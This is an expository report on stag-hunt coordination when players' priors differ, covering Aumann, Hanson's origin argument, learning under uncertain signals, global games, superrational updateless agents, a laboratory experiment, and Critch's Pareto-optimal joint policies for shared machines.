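The limit applies to the probability of a mismatch under the shared prior. If that prior is accurate, at most 3/8 of a long series of hunts will be mismatches. If it is badly wrong, Ann and Ben could mismatch more often, and they would be equally surprised.

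Aumann's players also treat the partner's action as fixed when they consider switching. He discussed the worry that a player who conditions on their own choice seems to be using it to predict the partner's, and answered that the player is conditioning on the information that led to the choice. An updateless agent that relies on logical correlation with its partner would not accept this reasoning, so the 3/8 limit does not apply to it directly.

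### The stag hunt without a common prior

Brandenburger and Dekel (1987), in *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, showed that common knowledge of rationality, without a common prior, allows each player to choose any rationalizable action. The procedure for finding these actions first removes every action that is not a best reply to any belief about the partner. It then removes every action that is not a best reply to any belief that excludes the partner's removed actions, and repeats this step until no more actions can be removed.

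In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, iterated elimination of strictly dominated strategies removes cooperation at the first step, so self-interested players defect whatever their priors. In the stag hunt, either action can be the best reply, depending on how confident a hunter is that the partner will hunt stag. Neither action is eliminated, so all four outcomes are possible.

Suppose Ann and Ben play a stag hunt. Ann is certain that Ben will choose Stag, and she thinks he is rational and certain that she will choose Stag too. Ben is certain that Ann will choose Hare, and he thinks she is rational and certain that he will choose Hare too. Ann therefore chooses Stag and Ben chooses Hare, which leaves Ann with nothing. Each is rational, as the other believes, but wrong about what the other will do. Their beliefs cannot come from a shared prior that gives this outcome positive probability, because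 then neither could be certain that it would not happen.

Dropping the common prior also lets a single player assign a higher probability to a mismatch. Ann's prior only has to satisfy her own two conditions, so this probability could be as high as 3/4. It would reach 3/4 if she always chose Hare and expected Ben to choose Stag three times in four.

Aumann gave a starker example in which one player's winnings are always the other's losses. Each player has one safe action and two risky ones. If both play safe, one wins 1 from the other. If both take risks, one wins 9, depending on which risky actions they choose. With different priors, each can expect to win two times in three. Each then expects to win 9 × ⅔ − 9 × ⅓ = 3 by taking a risk, compared with 2 by playing safe. Both expect to win 3, although their winnings must add up to zero.

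Aumann concluded that allowing different priors leads to much weaker predictions and hides the conflict of interest that game theory is supposed to study. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* disputes the widespread claim that "anything can happen" without a common prior. The prisoner's dilemma supports that reply, since the players' options are just as limited in that case. In the stag hunt, though, the common-prior assumption accounted for most of the limits on what could happen.

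An observer may find it hard to tell whether different priors caused a mismatch. Brandenburger, Dekel and Geanakoplos showed in 1992 that different priors and errors in processing information are interchangeable in their effect on players' decisions. Someone who watched Ben take the hare could suppose that his prior differs from Ann's, or that he shares her prior and misreads the evidence.

### Must rational players share a prior?

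Aumann called the common prior the only part of his model that did not follow automatically from the Bayesian approach, so he defended it separately. He asked why economists let people have different utilities but not different probabilities. He answered that utilities express tastes, and it would be silly to look for an unbiased taste, but people do look for unbiased probabilities. They ask experts for them and criticise each other for wishful thinking. He saw "no rational basis" for people with exactly the same information to hold different probabilities.

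In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris (1995) took up the same question and was not persuaded. He thought that perhaps the most compelling argument against the assumption was that it implies people could never publicly disagree, even if they began with different information, yet apparently rational people do so all the time. A defender of the assumption could reply that these people are less rational than they seem, or that their probabilities are not common knowledge. The first reply makes the assumption very hard to refute. The second is plausible for a passing quarrel, but less so for two experts who have argued for years.

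Aumann's distinction between tastes and probabilities is harder to defend for updateless agents. Dai leaned towards treating a prior as a measure of how much an agent cares about each possible world. On that reading a prior is closer to a taste, and asking an expert for the correct one makes little sense. Someone who thinks of a prior as a belief can still use Aumann's argument, but has to explain where the correct prior comes from.

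Faruk Gul raised a different objection to the assumption in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998). He considered two interpretations of Aumann's model. On the first, the model is only a compact description of what the players now believe about the world and about each other. There was then never a stage at which the players had no information, so it means nothing to assume that they had the same prior at that stage. On the second, the players actually started from such a stage. Gul regarded this idea as distinctly un-Bayesian, and he thought it problematic on this interpretation for players to have a common prior or beliefs about their own actions.

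Aumann replied the same year. According to Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, Aumann held that common knowledge of rationality implies common priors, since rational agents with the same information should have the same beliefs. This restates Aumann's view of what rationality requires, and Hanson lists Morris and Gul among those it did not convince.

Other theorists, including Bonanno and Nehring (1996) in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, expressed the assumption using only the players' present beliefs, without the earlier stage. When there are finitely many possibilities, the players' beliefs could have come from a common prior exactly when there is no bet that both would commonly know to be favourable to each of them. Ann and Ben both want to trade the 0.75 ticket, so they fail this test and their beliefs could not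 have come from a common prior.

Detecting a prior mismatch can still be difficult. Lipman (1995), in *Approximately Common Priors*, proved that if the players' priors rule out the same things, there is always a model with a common prior that reproduces their beliefs up to any chosen finite level. Ann could report what she believes, what she thinks Ben believes, what she thinks Ben thinks she believes, and so on for a hundred levels, and her answers would still fit a common prior. This is compatible with the 3/8 limit because the limit applies to the average over all the states in the model, while Ann's answers describe the players' beliefs in only one state, and the common prior may give that state very little weight.

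Gul's objection seems to have less force against updateless agents, which he was not writing about. If an ordinary hunter now gives the stranger a 4/5 chance of cooperating, the hunter will act the same way whether that number came from a prior of 2/3 and one favourable sign or from some other prior and other evidence. In the pledge game, by contrast, an updateless agent that has already seen Red still uses its prior for Green to decide whether to pay. The agent acts from the stage that Gul considered meaningless, so whether two such agents share a prior is a real question with practical consequences. Aumann's players are an intermediate case. They consider signals that they know they did not receive, because the partner does not know which signal they received, but they choose using the signal they have.

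This makes a common prior easier to define for updateless agents, but not more likely. If anything, they need a common prior more than updateful agents do, since the pledge game showed that different priors can keep updateless agents from agreeing even after updateful agents would have agreed.

### Hanson's argument from origins

Hanson tried to show that rational agents should have the same prior by asking where their priors came from. Standard models cannot represent this question because they make every agent's prior common knowledge, even if the priors differ. Agents in these models cannot be uncertain about anybody's prior, unlike the optimist and the pessimist in the pledge game. Hanson added an earlier stage at which nobody knows which priors the agents will get. At this stage, each agent has a pre-prior, which includes beliefs about the process that assigns priors.

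He then imposed one condition, pre-rationality, which requires each agent's prior to equal its pre-prior conditioned on the priors that all the agents received. Pre-priors can differ between agents.

Suppose Ann and Ben are siblings whose attitudes to strangers come from their genes. Ann's prior that the stranger is cooperative is 2/3 and Ben's is 1/2. Ann thinks that inheritance could equally well have given each of them the other's prior, and that who got which prior is unrelated to whether the stranger is cooperative. Pre-rationality requires Ann's pre-prior to give the stranger a 2/3 chance of being cooperative, given the priors they actually have. Since she thinks the assignment is irrelevant, her pre-prior must also give 2/3 if the priors were exchanged. But in that case her own prior would be 1/2, so pre-rationality requires her pre-prior to give 1/2. She cannot satisfy both requirements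 unless the two priors are equal.

Ann can keep her prior only if she believes that she would not have been more trusting unless strangers really were more trustworthy. She must also believe that Ben's prior is uninformative once she knows her own. Ben must believe the same about his own prior and Ann's. Hanson gives the example of two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite, and who attribute the disagreement to their priors. Each must believe that the process that produced their own prior was sensitive to the size of the universe and that the process that produced the other's was not, except insofar as the two priors vary together. Ordinary genetic inheritance cannot produce this difference in sensitivity, and Hanson thought that children copying the adults around them would not produce it either. People who agree about how their priors arose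 should therefore have the same prior.

The argument requires only that one agent's beliefs be consistent, so it is harder to dismiss than the claim that rational people must agree. But priors could still differ. Ann and Ben could have different pre-priors and so disagree about where their priors came from. Hanson's title allows for this. They could also reject pre-rationality, arguing that an imagined agent that does not yet have a prior has no authority over a real one. And if a prior measures how much an agent cares about different worlds, it cannot be accurate or inaccurate, so Ann can keep hers without thinking it more accurate than Ben's.

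Even if Hanson's argument succeeds, Ann and Ben may still disagree. It might convince both that their priors are arbitrary without showing which prior to adopt instead. A later section discusses proposals for constructing a common prior, which aim to solve this problem.

### Does shared evidence remove the difference?

Many economists defend the common prior by arguing that experience will produce it. Aumann recalled that Leonard Savage, whose theory of subjective probability underlies most of this work, often pointed out that all reasonable priors lead to similar conclusions after enough observations. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a more general version in 1962, known as the merging of opinions. If two people give positive probability to the same events, their predictions about future observations converge as they see more of the same data.

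The condition matters because updating cannot raise a probability of zero. If Ben is certain from the start that the stranger will never cooperate, no evidence will change his mind. But suppose Ann starts with a probability of 2/3 that the stranger will cooperate and Ben with 1/2, and both are certain that each sign about the stranger is right 70% of the time. After ten signs, seven of them favourable, Ann is at about 98% and Ben at about 97%, and both will hunt stag with the stranger.

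*Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2006) showed that this result depends on people being sure how to read the evidence. In its basic model, two people watch the same endless series of signals, each pointing to one of two possible states of the world. If both people are sure that signals are right more often than wrong, they will eventually agree, even if they differ about how often signals are right. They will not eventually agree if they give some probability to every possible degree of reliability, including the possibility that signals are usually misleading.

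A simplified version of the model shows why. Suppose Ann and Ben both think there is a 2/3 chance that the signs about the stranger are right 70% of the time, and a 1/3 chance that they are right only 30% of the time. They watch the signs forever, and 70% turn out to be favourable. Either the stranger is cooperative and the signs are reliable, or the stranger is uncooperative and the signs are misleading. Both hypotheses fit the record equally well. Since the signs were twice as likely to be reliable as misleading, the record only doubles the odds that the stranger is cooperative. Ann ends at 4/5 and Ben at 2/3. The endless series has moved them no further than the single sign they saw earlier, and they are still on opposite sides of the stag hunt's threshold.

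Acemoglu and colleagues give a general formula. If π is a person's prior for a state and ρ is the long-run share of signals that favour it, the person's probability for that state approaches

1 / (1 + [(1 − π)/π] × *R*(ρ)),

where *R*(ρ) is how much more likely the person thinks it is that the signals would show that share in the other state than in this one. When people are sure that the signals are reliable, a share above one half makes *R* zero, so the prior drops out of the formula. When they are unsure, *R* stays above zero and the prior continues to matter. Two people who read signals in the same way but have different priors will then disagree forever, and both will know in advance that this will happen.

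This is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins, because Ann and Ben do come to agree about future signs, both expecting 70% of them to be favourable. They still disagree about whether the stranger is cooperative, which determines their payoffs. Acemoglu and colleagues compare this to the argument over whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Agreeing about how often reports would mention the weapons would not have settled whether they existed.

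Shared evidence can also create disagreement. Suppose Ann and Ben both begin at 1/2 about the stranger, but Ann gives a 9/10 chance to the signs being reliable and Ben gives only 2/3. After they see the same endless record, with 70% of the signs favourable, Ann is at 9/10 and Ben is at 2/3, on opposite sides of the threshold.

Even very small doubts about reliability can prevent agreement. Acemoglu and colleagues let these doubts shrink towards nothing while the two people continue to expect slightly different shares of favourable signals. Each is then almost sure of learning the truth, but may expect the other to be surprised by the share that appears. If the other person thought large surprises were very unlikely, as under a normal distribution, they attribute the discrepancy to chance and still learn the truth. If they thought large surprises were more likely, as under a Pareto distribution,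 they doubt the signals because of the discrepancy, and the disagreement lasts.

Acemoglu and colleagues also describe a game in which this kind of learning ruins coordination. Two players each choose α or β and always get the same payoff as each other. In the first of two possible states of the world, they get 2 each if both choose α and nothing if both choose β. In the second, they get nothing if both choose α and 1 each if both choose β. In either state, they get 1/2 each if their choices differ. Suppose both give the first state a probability of 0.6. With no further information, both choose α and expect 1.2. If they could first learn the state for certain, they would expect 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, so it would be worth waiting.

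Now suppose the players expect slightly different shares of signals, and each would take an unexpected share as strong evidence that the signals were misleading. Both then foresee that, after watching the signals, they will be almost certain of opposite states. One will choose α, the other β, and each will get 1/2. Both would rather play at once, while they still agree about the state, than wait for evidence they will interpret differently.

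Their other coordination example is closer to a stag hunt. Each player can invest or stay out. Staying out pays 0, investing together pays each player θ, and investing alone pays θ − 1. When θ is between 0 and 1, investing is better if the partner invests with probability above 1 − θ. The players see infinitely many public signals that depend on both θ and an unknown bias, and each gets a slightly inaccurate private reading of the bias. Each player then invests only if their own estimate of θ is above about 1/2, which is when investing is risk-dominant. If both knew the bias exactly, they would both know θ, and investing together and staying out together would both remain equilibria. The players share a prior throughout, and their beliefs differ only because of their private readings.

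## What a stag hunt needs when the players' priors differ

In the investment game that closed the previous section, small private errors pushed both players towards the risk-dominant action, even though they shared a prior and a better outcome was available. Economists call this a global game, in which players who want to coordinate each get a slightly inaccurate private signal about the payoffs. Carlsson and van Damme introduced global games in 1993 and showed that, with two players and two actions, both players choose the risk-dominant action as the errors shrink to zero. *Investor Sentiments* (Izmalkov and Yildiz, 2010) keeps the inaccurate signals but gives each player a separate prior about the errors. We can use its result to calculate what two hunters with different priors must believe about each other before both hunt the stag.

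### The game and its signals

The players have the same payoffs as in the earlier investment game, where θ is the value of the project.

| | Second player: invest | Second player: stay out |
|---|---|---|
| **First player: invest** | θ and θ | θ − 1 and 0 |
| **First player: stay out** | 0 and θ − 1 | 0 and 0 |

When θ is between 0 and 1, the game is a stag hunt. We can put the version with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0 in this form by subtracting 3 from every payoff and dividing by 4, which doesn't change how the actions compare. Hunting Stag together is then worth 1/4, hunting it alone −3/4, and Hare 0, so θ is 1/4 and the confidence threshold, 1 − θ, is still 3/4.

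Neither player knows θ exactly. Each sees a private signal

*x* = θ + εη,

where η is an error between −1 and 1 and ε sets how much the errors matter. Before the signals arrive, both players regard every value of θ in a wide range as equally likely, and both think their own signal is right on average. A player who sees *x* therefore also estimates θ at *x*.

The players can disagree only about the errors. Ann and Ben each have their own prior over both errors, and these priors are common knowledge. Izmalkov and Yildiz initially assume that the priors are symmetric, so that Ann thinks about Ben's error exactly as Ben thinks about hers.

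A player with a higher signal is more optimistic about the project. Izmalkov and Yildiz define *q* as the probability that a player gives to the partner having the higher signal. This probability is the only feature of the players' beliefs about each other that affects what they do.

### Why the signal plus *q* must exceed 1

Players don't invest after a signal below 0, because the project would lose money even with a partner, and they all invest after a signal above 1, because it would make money even without one. The argument works inwards from these two cases to the signals between 0 and 1.

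Suppose both players know that anyone with a signal above some bar *b* will invest. The bar starts at 1. If Ann's signal is exactly *b*, she gives probability *q* to Ben's being higher, in which case he invests. The chance that he stays out is therefore at most 1 − *q*, and since a partner who stays out costs her 1, investing is worth at least

*b* − (1 − *q*).

This is positive as long as *b* is above 1 − *q*, so Ann invests at the bar and would also invest after a slightly lower signal. The bar therefore moves down, and the same argument repeats until the bar reaches 1 − *q*.

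A second bar rises from 0. Suppose both players know that anyone with a signal below *b* will stay out. If Ann's signal is *b*, she thinks Ben's is lower with probability 1 − *q*, so investing is worth at most *b* − (1 − *q*) to her. This is negative while *b* is below 1 − *q*, so she stays out, and the bar rises until it meets the first one at 1 − *q*. A player therefore invests if *x* + *q* is greater than 1 and stays out if *x* + *q* is less than 1.

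The argument assumes only that the players are rational and that this is common knowledge, not that they are in an equilibrium. In the plain stag hunt, these assumptions allow any of the four outcomes. Except when a signal falls near the cutoff, private signals reduce these to one, and *q* determines which one remains.

A common prior makes *q* equal to 1/2. If Ann and Ben assign the same probabilities to the errors, the chance that Ben's error is higher and the chance that Ann's is higher add up to 1, and by symmetry they are equal. The players therefore invest when their signals exceed 1/2, which is when investing is risk-dominant.

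Morris and Yildiz (2019), in *Crises*, say that a player in this position has uniform rank beliefs, meaning that the player thinks their signal is equally likely to hold any rank among the players' signals. When the errors are not tiny, even a common prior may not produce such beliefs. A player whose return is somewhat better than expected attributes part of the surprise to luck and concludes that others probably did worse. After a very large surprise, the player attributes nearly all of it to a shock that affected everyone, provided that common shocks have fatter tails than individual ones. The player is then again unsure whether others did better or worse, and takes the risk-dominant action.

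### Two hunts

In the hunt with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, θ is 1/4, so both hunters choose Stag only if *q*, the probability each assigns to the other having the more optimistic signal, is above 3/4. With a common prior, *q* is 1/2 and both take the hare, although each knows almost exactly what the stag is worth and knows that the other does too.

If *q* is 0.8 for both of them, the cutoff falls to 0.2 and they catch the stag. Their beliefs about the errors can't both be accurate, because over a long series of hunts Ann and Ben can't each have the higher signal 80% of the time. But the mistake doesn't hurt either hunter, since each correctly expects the other to choose Stag. Correcting it might leave them worse off. If they compared their past signals, found that each had been the more optimistic about half the time, and expected this to continue, *q* would move to 1/2 and they would go back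 to hunting hare.

Different priors can also prevent cooperation that a common prior would secure. Suppose a share of the stag is worth 5 and a hare 2. In the units of the investment game, θ is 0.6. Stag is risk-dominant, because a hunter who thinks the partner equally likely to choose Stag or Hare expects 2.5 from Stag and 2 from Hare. Hunters with a common prior would use the cutoff of 0.5 and choose Stag. If *q* is 0.3, the cutoff rises to 0.7, which is above θ, so both choose Hare and each gets 2 instead of 5.

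The value of *q* matters to hunters who both have signals close to 0.6, even though, when the errors are tiny, each is practically certain that the other's signal is below 0.7 and that the other will therefore choose Hare. The doubt about who is more optimistic directly affects only a hunter right at a bar, but each position of the bar depends on the one before it. Doubts about signals that neither hunter received therefore determine what they both do.

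### Unbiased signals and very small errors

Izmalkov and Yildiz show that *q* can take any value between 0 and 1 even when it is common knowledge that all the signals are right on average, so it can differ from 1/2 without the players suspecting each other of wishful thinking. For example, Ann might think that her own errors are negligible and that Ben's signal is too high by a quarter of the largest possible error eight times in ten, and too low by the whole of it the other two times. These errors average out, since 0.8 × 0.25 equals 0.2 × 1, but Ann's *q* for Ben is 0.8. If Ben thinks the same about Ann, both will hunt stag at 1/4, whether the largest possible error is a tenth or a millionth.

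If the players suspect each other of a bias, the suspected bias has a larger effect when their signals are more accurate. Suppose each thinks the partner's signals run 0.01 too high, and that both players' errors otherwise follow independent bell curves with the same standard deviation.

| Standard deviation of the errors | *q* | Cutoff for investing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
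| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 0.005 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The suspected bias is the same in every row. It has little effect when it is small compared with the errors, but when the two are the same size it is just large enough to make the hunters choose Stag at 1/4. If each hunter thought the partner's signals ran 0.01 too low, the cutoff would move the same distance the other way, to 0.76 in the third row. Izmalkov and Yildiz prove more generally that, in large groups, dividing the errors by some number has the same effect on *q* as multiplying the bias by that number. A bias of 0.01 would barely affect the decision of a single investor acting alone.

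The priors need not be symmetric. If Ann thinks Ben's signals run high and Ben thinks Ann's run low, one adjusted value of *q* still describes the pair. In the bell-curve example, that value depends on the average of the two suspected biases, so a trusting player and an equally wary one end up at 1/2, as they would with a common prior. As the errors vanish, both players also approach the same cutoff, so they almost never fail to match. The trusting and wary hunters earlier in the report did fail to match, and one went after the stag alone. Ann and Ben know each other's priors, and their private signals leave each of them only one action to expect of the other. Their disagreement affects which equilibrium they reach together, and it may lead them to the worse one.

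Similar results hold in wider classes of games. Morris, Shin and Yildiz, in *Common belief foundations of global games*, prove that a single rationalizable action remains whenever the players are close to having common certainty about their rank beliefs, meaning the probability each gives to having the higher payoff parameter. Balbus, Greinecker and colleagues (2025), in *Interim Correlated Rationalizability in Large Games*, extend the argument to populations so large that no individual affects the outcome, without requiring a common prior. Kuhle (2013), in *A Global Game with Heterogenous Priors*, lets the players disagree about the state itself instead of the errors, and finds that substantial public disagreement leads to a single equilibrium. When the disagreement is small, there may be one equilibrium or several, depending on how precise the private signals are relative to the priors.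 A single equilibrium makes the partner predictable, but it can still be one in which nobody invests.

### Treating two policies as one choice

A cutoff is a policy because it gives an action for every signal. If Ann takes Ben's policy as fixed, her payoff after one signal doesn't depend on what she would have done after another, so Izmalkov and Yildiz's result applies unchanged to updateless hunters.

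It does not apply if Ann's choice of cutoff also settles Ben's. Douglas Hofstadter proposed a version of this idea in 1983 and called it superrationality. *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality On Symmetric Games* (2017) quotes his argument that if reasoning dictates an answer, everyone should independently come to it. Superrational players in a symmetric game therefore compare only the outcomes in which they all act alike. In a coordination game where two such players want to eat together and both prefer pizza to sushi, they choose pizza.

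Suppose Ann and Ben are exact copies and know it, so that each can choose one cutoff *c* for both. Under Ann's prior, the cutoff affects her payoff in two ways. She gets θ whenever she invests, which is worth *x* on average after a signal of *x*. She also loses 1 whenever she invests and Ben doesn't, which happens only if *c* falls between their two signals. Since they think all values of θ equally likely, *c* is equally likely to fall between the signals wherever they set it, so moving it doesn't change the expected loss. The best shared cutoff is therefore 0, because Ann then invests after every positive signal and no negative one. If some values of θ were likelier than others, the expected loss would vary with *c*, but it would shrink along with the signal errors, and the best shared cutoff would approach 0. Such hunters cooperate whenever cooperation pays, including when θ is 1/4, 0.6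 or even 0.01.

This calculation does not use *q*. Ann and Ben could disagree completely about the errors and still agree that 0 is the best cutoff for both to have. So their disagreement about the errors can't explain why they would end up at 1 − *q*.

A shared cutoff of 0 is not an equilibrium for players who take each other's policies as fixed. Suppose Ben's cutoff is 0 and Ann gets a signal barely above it. She thinks Ben's signal is below 0 with a probability of about 1 − *q*, so she expects to lose nearly that much by investing. She does slightly better by raising her own cutoff a little. Ben, expecting this, raises his a little further, and this continues until both cutoffs reach 1 − *q*. Each step brings only a tiny gain, but when θ is 1/4 and *q* is 1/2, the steps together make them miss the stag. Copies avoid this because Ann knows that if she raised her cutoff, Ben would have raised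 his too, and she would gain nothing.

Ann may reason this way only if Ben's calculation will give the same result as hers, and it may not if their priors differ. Mirror-image priors are a borderline case, since a program that described every prior in terms of "my error" and "my partner's error" would receive the same input from both hunters. The hunters could still treat their policies as one choice if both knew this. If their priors differ in other ways, each has only some credence that the other's policy will match.

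A constructed example shows how that credence can change a player's cutoff. Suppose Ann gives credence *m* to Ben's using the same cutoff as she does, whichever she chooses, and 1 − *m* to his using the risk-dominant cutoff of 1/2 regardless of her choice. If she invests after a signal *x* below 1/2, she expects to be alone only in the second case, so her expected payoff from investing is about *x* − (1 − *m*). Her best cutoff is therefore 1 − *m* if *m* is above 1/2.

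| Credence in a match, *m* | Best cutoff | Choice when θ is 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Hare |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | Hare |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | either |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | Stag |
| 1 | 0 | Stag |

In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, Ann again has to be more than 75% confident to hunt the stag, but now she has to be confident that Ben will reach the same policy as she does, rather than that he is the more optimistic of the two. If her credence is 0.9 and Ben's is 0.6, and neither knows the other's, she hunts the stag while he takes the hare. Both prefer a shared cutoff of 0, and a common prior known to both would have given them a reason to use it.

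### An experiment with human players

In laboratory games of this kind, players did not use the cutoffs that the common-prior theory predicts. Szkup and Trevino (2020), in *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*, studied 202 students at New York University, who played 50 rounds in fixed pairs. In each round, a player could take a safe action worth 0 or a risky one that cost 18 tokens and returned θ tokens if it succeeded. The risky action succeeded if both players took it and θ was positive, or if θ was at least 100, whatever the partner did. The computer drew θ from a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 50. Everyone knew these facts, so the experiment gave both players a common prior.

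Two cutoffs for θ serve as reference points. The efficient cutoff is 18, because if the players always matched, both would do better taking the risky action whenever θ was above 18. The risk-dominant cutoff is 36, because if each thought the other equally likely to take either action, the risky action would have the higher expected payoff only when half of θ was above 18.

Szkup and Trevino varied the accuracy of the signals across groups. One set of groups only played the game. In each round, subjects in a second set also stated their best estimate of θ and, after choosing, the probability that their partner had taken the risky action. They earned money for accurate statements. More than 90% of subjects in the first set behaved as though they had a cutoff. The table gives the average cutoffs over the last 25 rounds.

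| Standard deviation of the signal's error | Predicted cutoff | Cutoff without questions about beliefs | Cutoff with questions about beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.3 | 27.6 | 19.2 |
| 10 | 28.3 | 40.2 | 28.8 |
| 20 | 18.7 | 35.8 | 40.7 |

The theory predicts lower cutoffs when signals are poor, because players then rely more on the prior, and a prior mean of 50 makes the risky action look good at a cost of 18. As the signals improve, the predicted cutoff rises towards 36. The subjects' cutoffs instead fell towards 18 with better signals. In another group, which saw θ exactly, the average cutoff was 22, and more than three-quarters of the subjects used the efficient cutoff of 18.

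Misjudging θ does not explain this. With the best signals, the subjects' estimates of θ were off by 1.2 on average, and the subjects gave their signals almost exactly the weight given by Bayes' rule. Their expectations of their partners did differ from the theory. They thought their partners more likely to take the risky action than the theory implied when the signals were best, and less likely when the signals were worst. These expectations were close to what the partners actually did, so subjects and their partners were cautious or bold together.

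Szkup and Trevino call the difference a sentiment and add it to the standard model as a number α, which is positive when a player overestimates the partner's willingness to take the risk. In the simplest case, where both players have the same α, the cutoff approaches

18 / Φ(α/√2)

as the errors vanish, where Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard bell curve. With an α of 0, Φ is 1/2 and the cutoff is 36. As α grows, Φ approaches 1 and the cutoff approaches 18. Φ(α/√2) is the probability that a player right at the cutoff gives to the partner's taking the risk, so it does the same work as *q*. Reading the table this way, the 19.2 of the group with the best signals suggests a probability of about 18/19.2, or 94%, where the common-prior theory allows 50%. The corresponding group without questions about beliefs gives about 65%. The gap between these groups suggests that being asked to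 think about the partner changed how people played.

The sentiments in this experiment arose differently from those of Izmalkov and Yildiz, whose players disagree about the errors. Szkup and Trevino's subjects knew how the computer produced the errors, but Szkup and Trevino think the subjects misjudged how their partner would read or use a signal. They also checked other explanations, including random mistakes, limited depth of reasoning and risk aversion, but none fitted all the results without strong assumptions. For risk aversion to explain the results, for example, people would have had to avoid risk when signals were poor and seek it to an extreme degree when they saw θ exactly.

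Van Huyck, Viriyavipart and Brown (2018) found a similar result in *When less information is good enough*, where groups played stag hunts in which the value of the safe action changed every period. Some groups saw this value and others got private signals of it. In both treatments play approached the payoff-dominant equilibrium, although the theory of global games predicts the risk-dominant one for private signals. The researchers warned that this may owe more to peculiarities of their design than to any general tendency towards payoff dominance. In some groups, many players started out cautious, and the bolder ones became more cautious when nobody joined them. *Coordination with Cognitive Noise* reports that human players' rate of coordination also depended on the range of games from which the experimenters had drawn the one being played.

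These results support the part of Izmalkov and Yildiz's theory that concerns beliefs about the partner. People at the cutoff do not automatically give the partner a one-half chance of hunting stag, and small errors in the signals do not force them to choose the risk-dominant action. Because the experiment gave everyone the same prior, it cannot show whether people would keep such beliefs after learning that a partner started from a different one.

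The results are weaker evidence about updateless agents. Updating and choosing a policy in advance lead to the same cutoff in this game, so the results cannot distinguish between them. They also don't show whether any subjects treated their own choice and their partner's as one. A subject who reasoned "my partner will think as I do" and a subject who simply trusted the partner would both have used a cutoff near 18 and stated a high probability that the partner had taken the risk. Szkup and Trevino asked about the partner only after the subject had chosen, so the answer may also reflect the subject's own choice. Long acquaintance is a less likely explanation for the low cutoffs, since a check in which partners changed every round produced similar cutoffs when signals were good.

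## Joint policies that both agents prefer although their beliefs differ

In the games so far, each player chose a policy alone and had to guess what the other would do. Agents who can make an agreement can instead settle on a joint policy, which consists of one policy for each of them, even if they disagree about the world. For example, if one shopkeeper expects a dry summer and another expects a wet one, the first can trade his umbrellas for the second's sun hats, and both will expect to gain.

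In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) worked out which agreements are worth making when the parties keep their own priors. He considered two owners, such as countries or a married couple, who share one machine that acts for both. A joint policy is equivalent to such a machine because it determines what both agents do.

### Critch's theorem

Call the parties Alice and Bob. Let E_A(π) be the payoff that Alice expects from a joint policy π, using her own prior and her own payoffs, and let E_B(π) be the same for Bob. A joint policy is Pareto-optimal if no other is better for one of them, by that person's own beliefs, without being worse for the other by the other's. Critch proved that every Pareto-optimal joint policy maximises

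*w* E_A(π) + (1 − *w*) E_B(π)

for some weight *w* between 0 and 1. Any joint policy that maximises this sum is also Pareto-optimal, as long as both weights are above zero.

We can see why by plotting each joint policy as a point, with Alice's expectation on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical axis. Alice and Bob can also toss a biased coin at the start to choose between two joint policies, which lets them reach any point on the line segment between the two. The available points therefore form a convex polygon. A Pareto-optimal policy lies on its upper-right boundary, and through any point there runs a straight line with the whole polygon on one side. The slope of that line gives the weights.

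Critch then combined the two decision problems into one mixed problem to find out how such a policy uses observations. In the mixed problem, a hidden coin comes up A with probability *w* and B otherwise. If it comes up A, the world works as Alice believes and the payoffs are hers; if B, the world works as Bob believes and the payoffs are his. A joint policy's expected payoff in this problem is the weighted sum above, so the Pareto-optimal policies are the ones that an ordinary decision maker would choose in it.

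An ordinary decision maker would learn about the hidden coin from what happens. An observation that Alice thought likely and Bob thought unlikely is evidence that the coin came up A. After observations *o*, the odds of A against B are *w* P_A(*o*) to (1 − *w*) P_B(*o*), and the best action *a* is the one that maximises

*w* P_A(*o*) E_A(*a* | *o*) + (1 − *w*) P_B(*o*) E_B(*a* | *o*),

where E_A(*a* | *o*) is what Alice expects from *a* after revising her own beliefs on *o*. The coin is fictional, but the weights change just as probabilities would. Whoever predicted the observations better gains weight, and the policy then favours that person's interests as well as that person's predictions.

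If Alice and Bob have the same prior, they give every observation the same probability, so the weights never change. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) use this to recover Harsanyi's older theorem that a group whose members agree about probabilities should maximise a fixed weighted sum of their utilities.

### Dividing a cake

In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. Neither cares about the colour.

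If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27, and so does Bob.

If Alice and Bob each start with a weight of 1/2, a red cake raises Alice's weight to 0.9 and lowers Bob's to 0.1. The robot then compares 0.9 × 30 = 27 for giving Alice everything, 20 for halving the cake and 0.1 × 30 = 3 for giving Bob everything. After a green cake, Alice's and Bob's numbers are swapped.

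A robot with fixed weights can't do this. If Alice's weight is always *r*, giving her the whole cake scores 30*r*, halving it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 30(1 − *r*), whatever the colour. The robot gives Bob everything if *r* is below 1/3, halves the cake if *r* is between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives Alice everything if *r* is above 2/3. Its choice could depend on colour only when *r* is exactly 1/3 or 2/3, where two options tie. At 1/3, for example, the robot might halve red cakes and give Bob the green ones, but Alice would never get more than 20. Every robot with fixed weights is therefore worse than the bet for at least one owner.

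### The weights in a simulation

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) builds the rule into a program that crosses a grid of squares. We again call its two owners Alice and Bob. Alice wants the program to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. Bob wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that the ground is icy, so that one move in five fails and the program slips to a neighbouring square.

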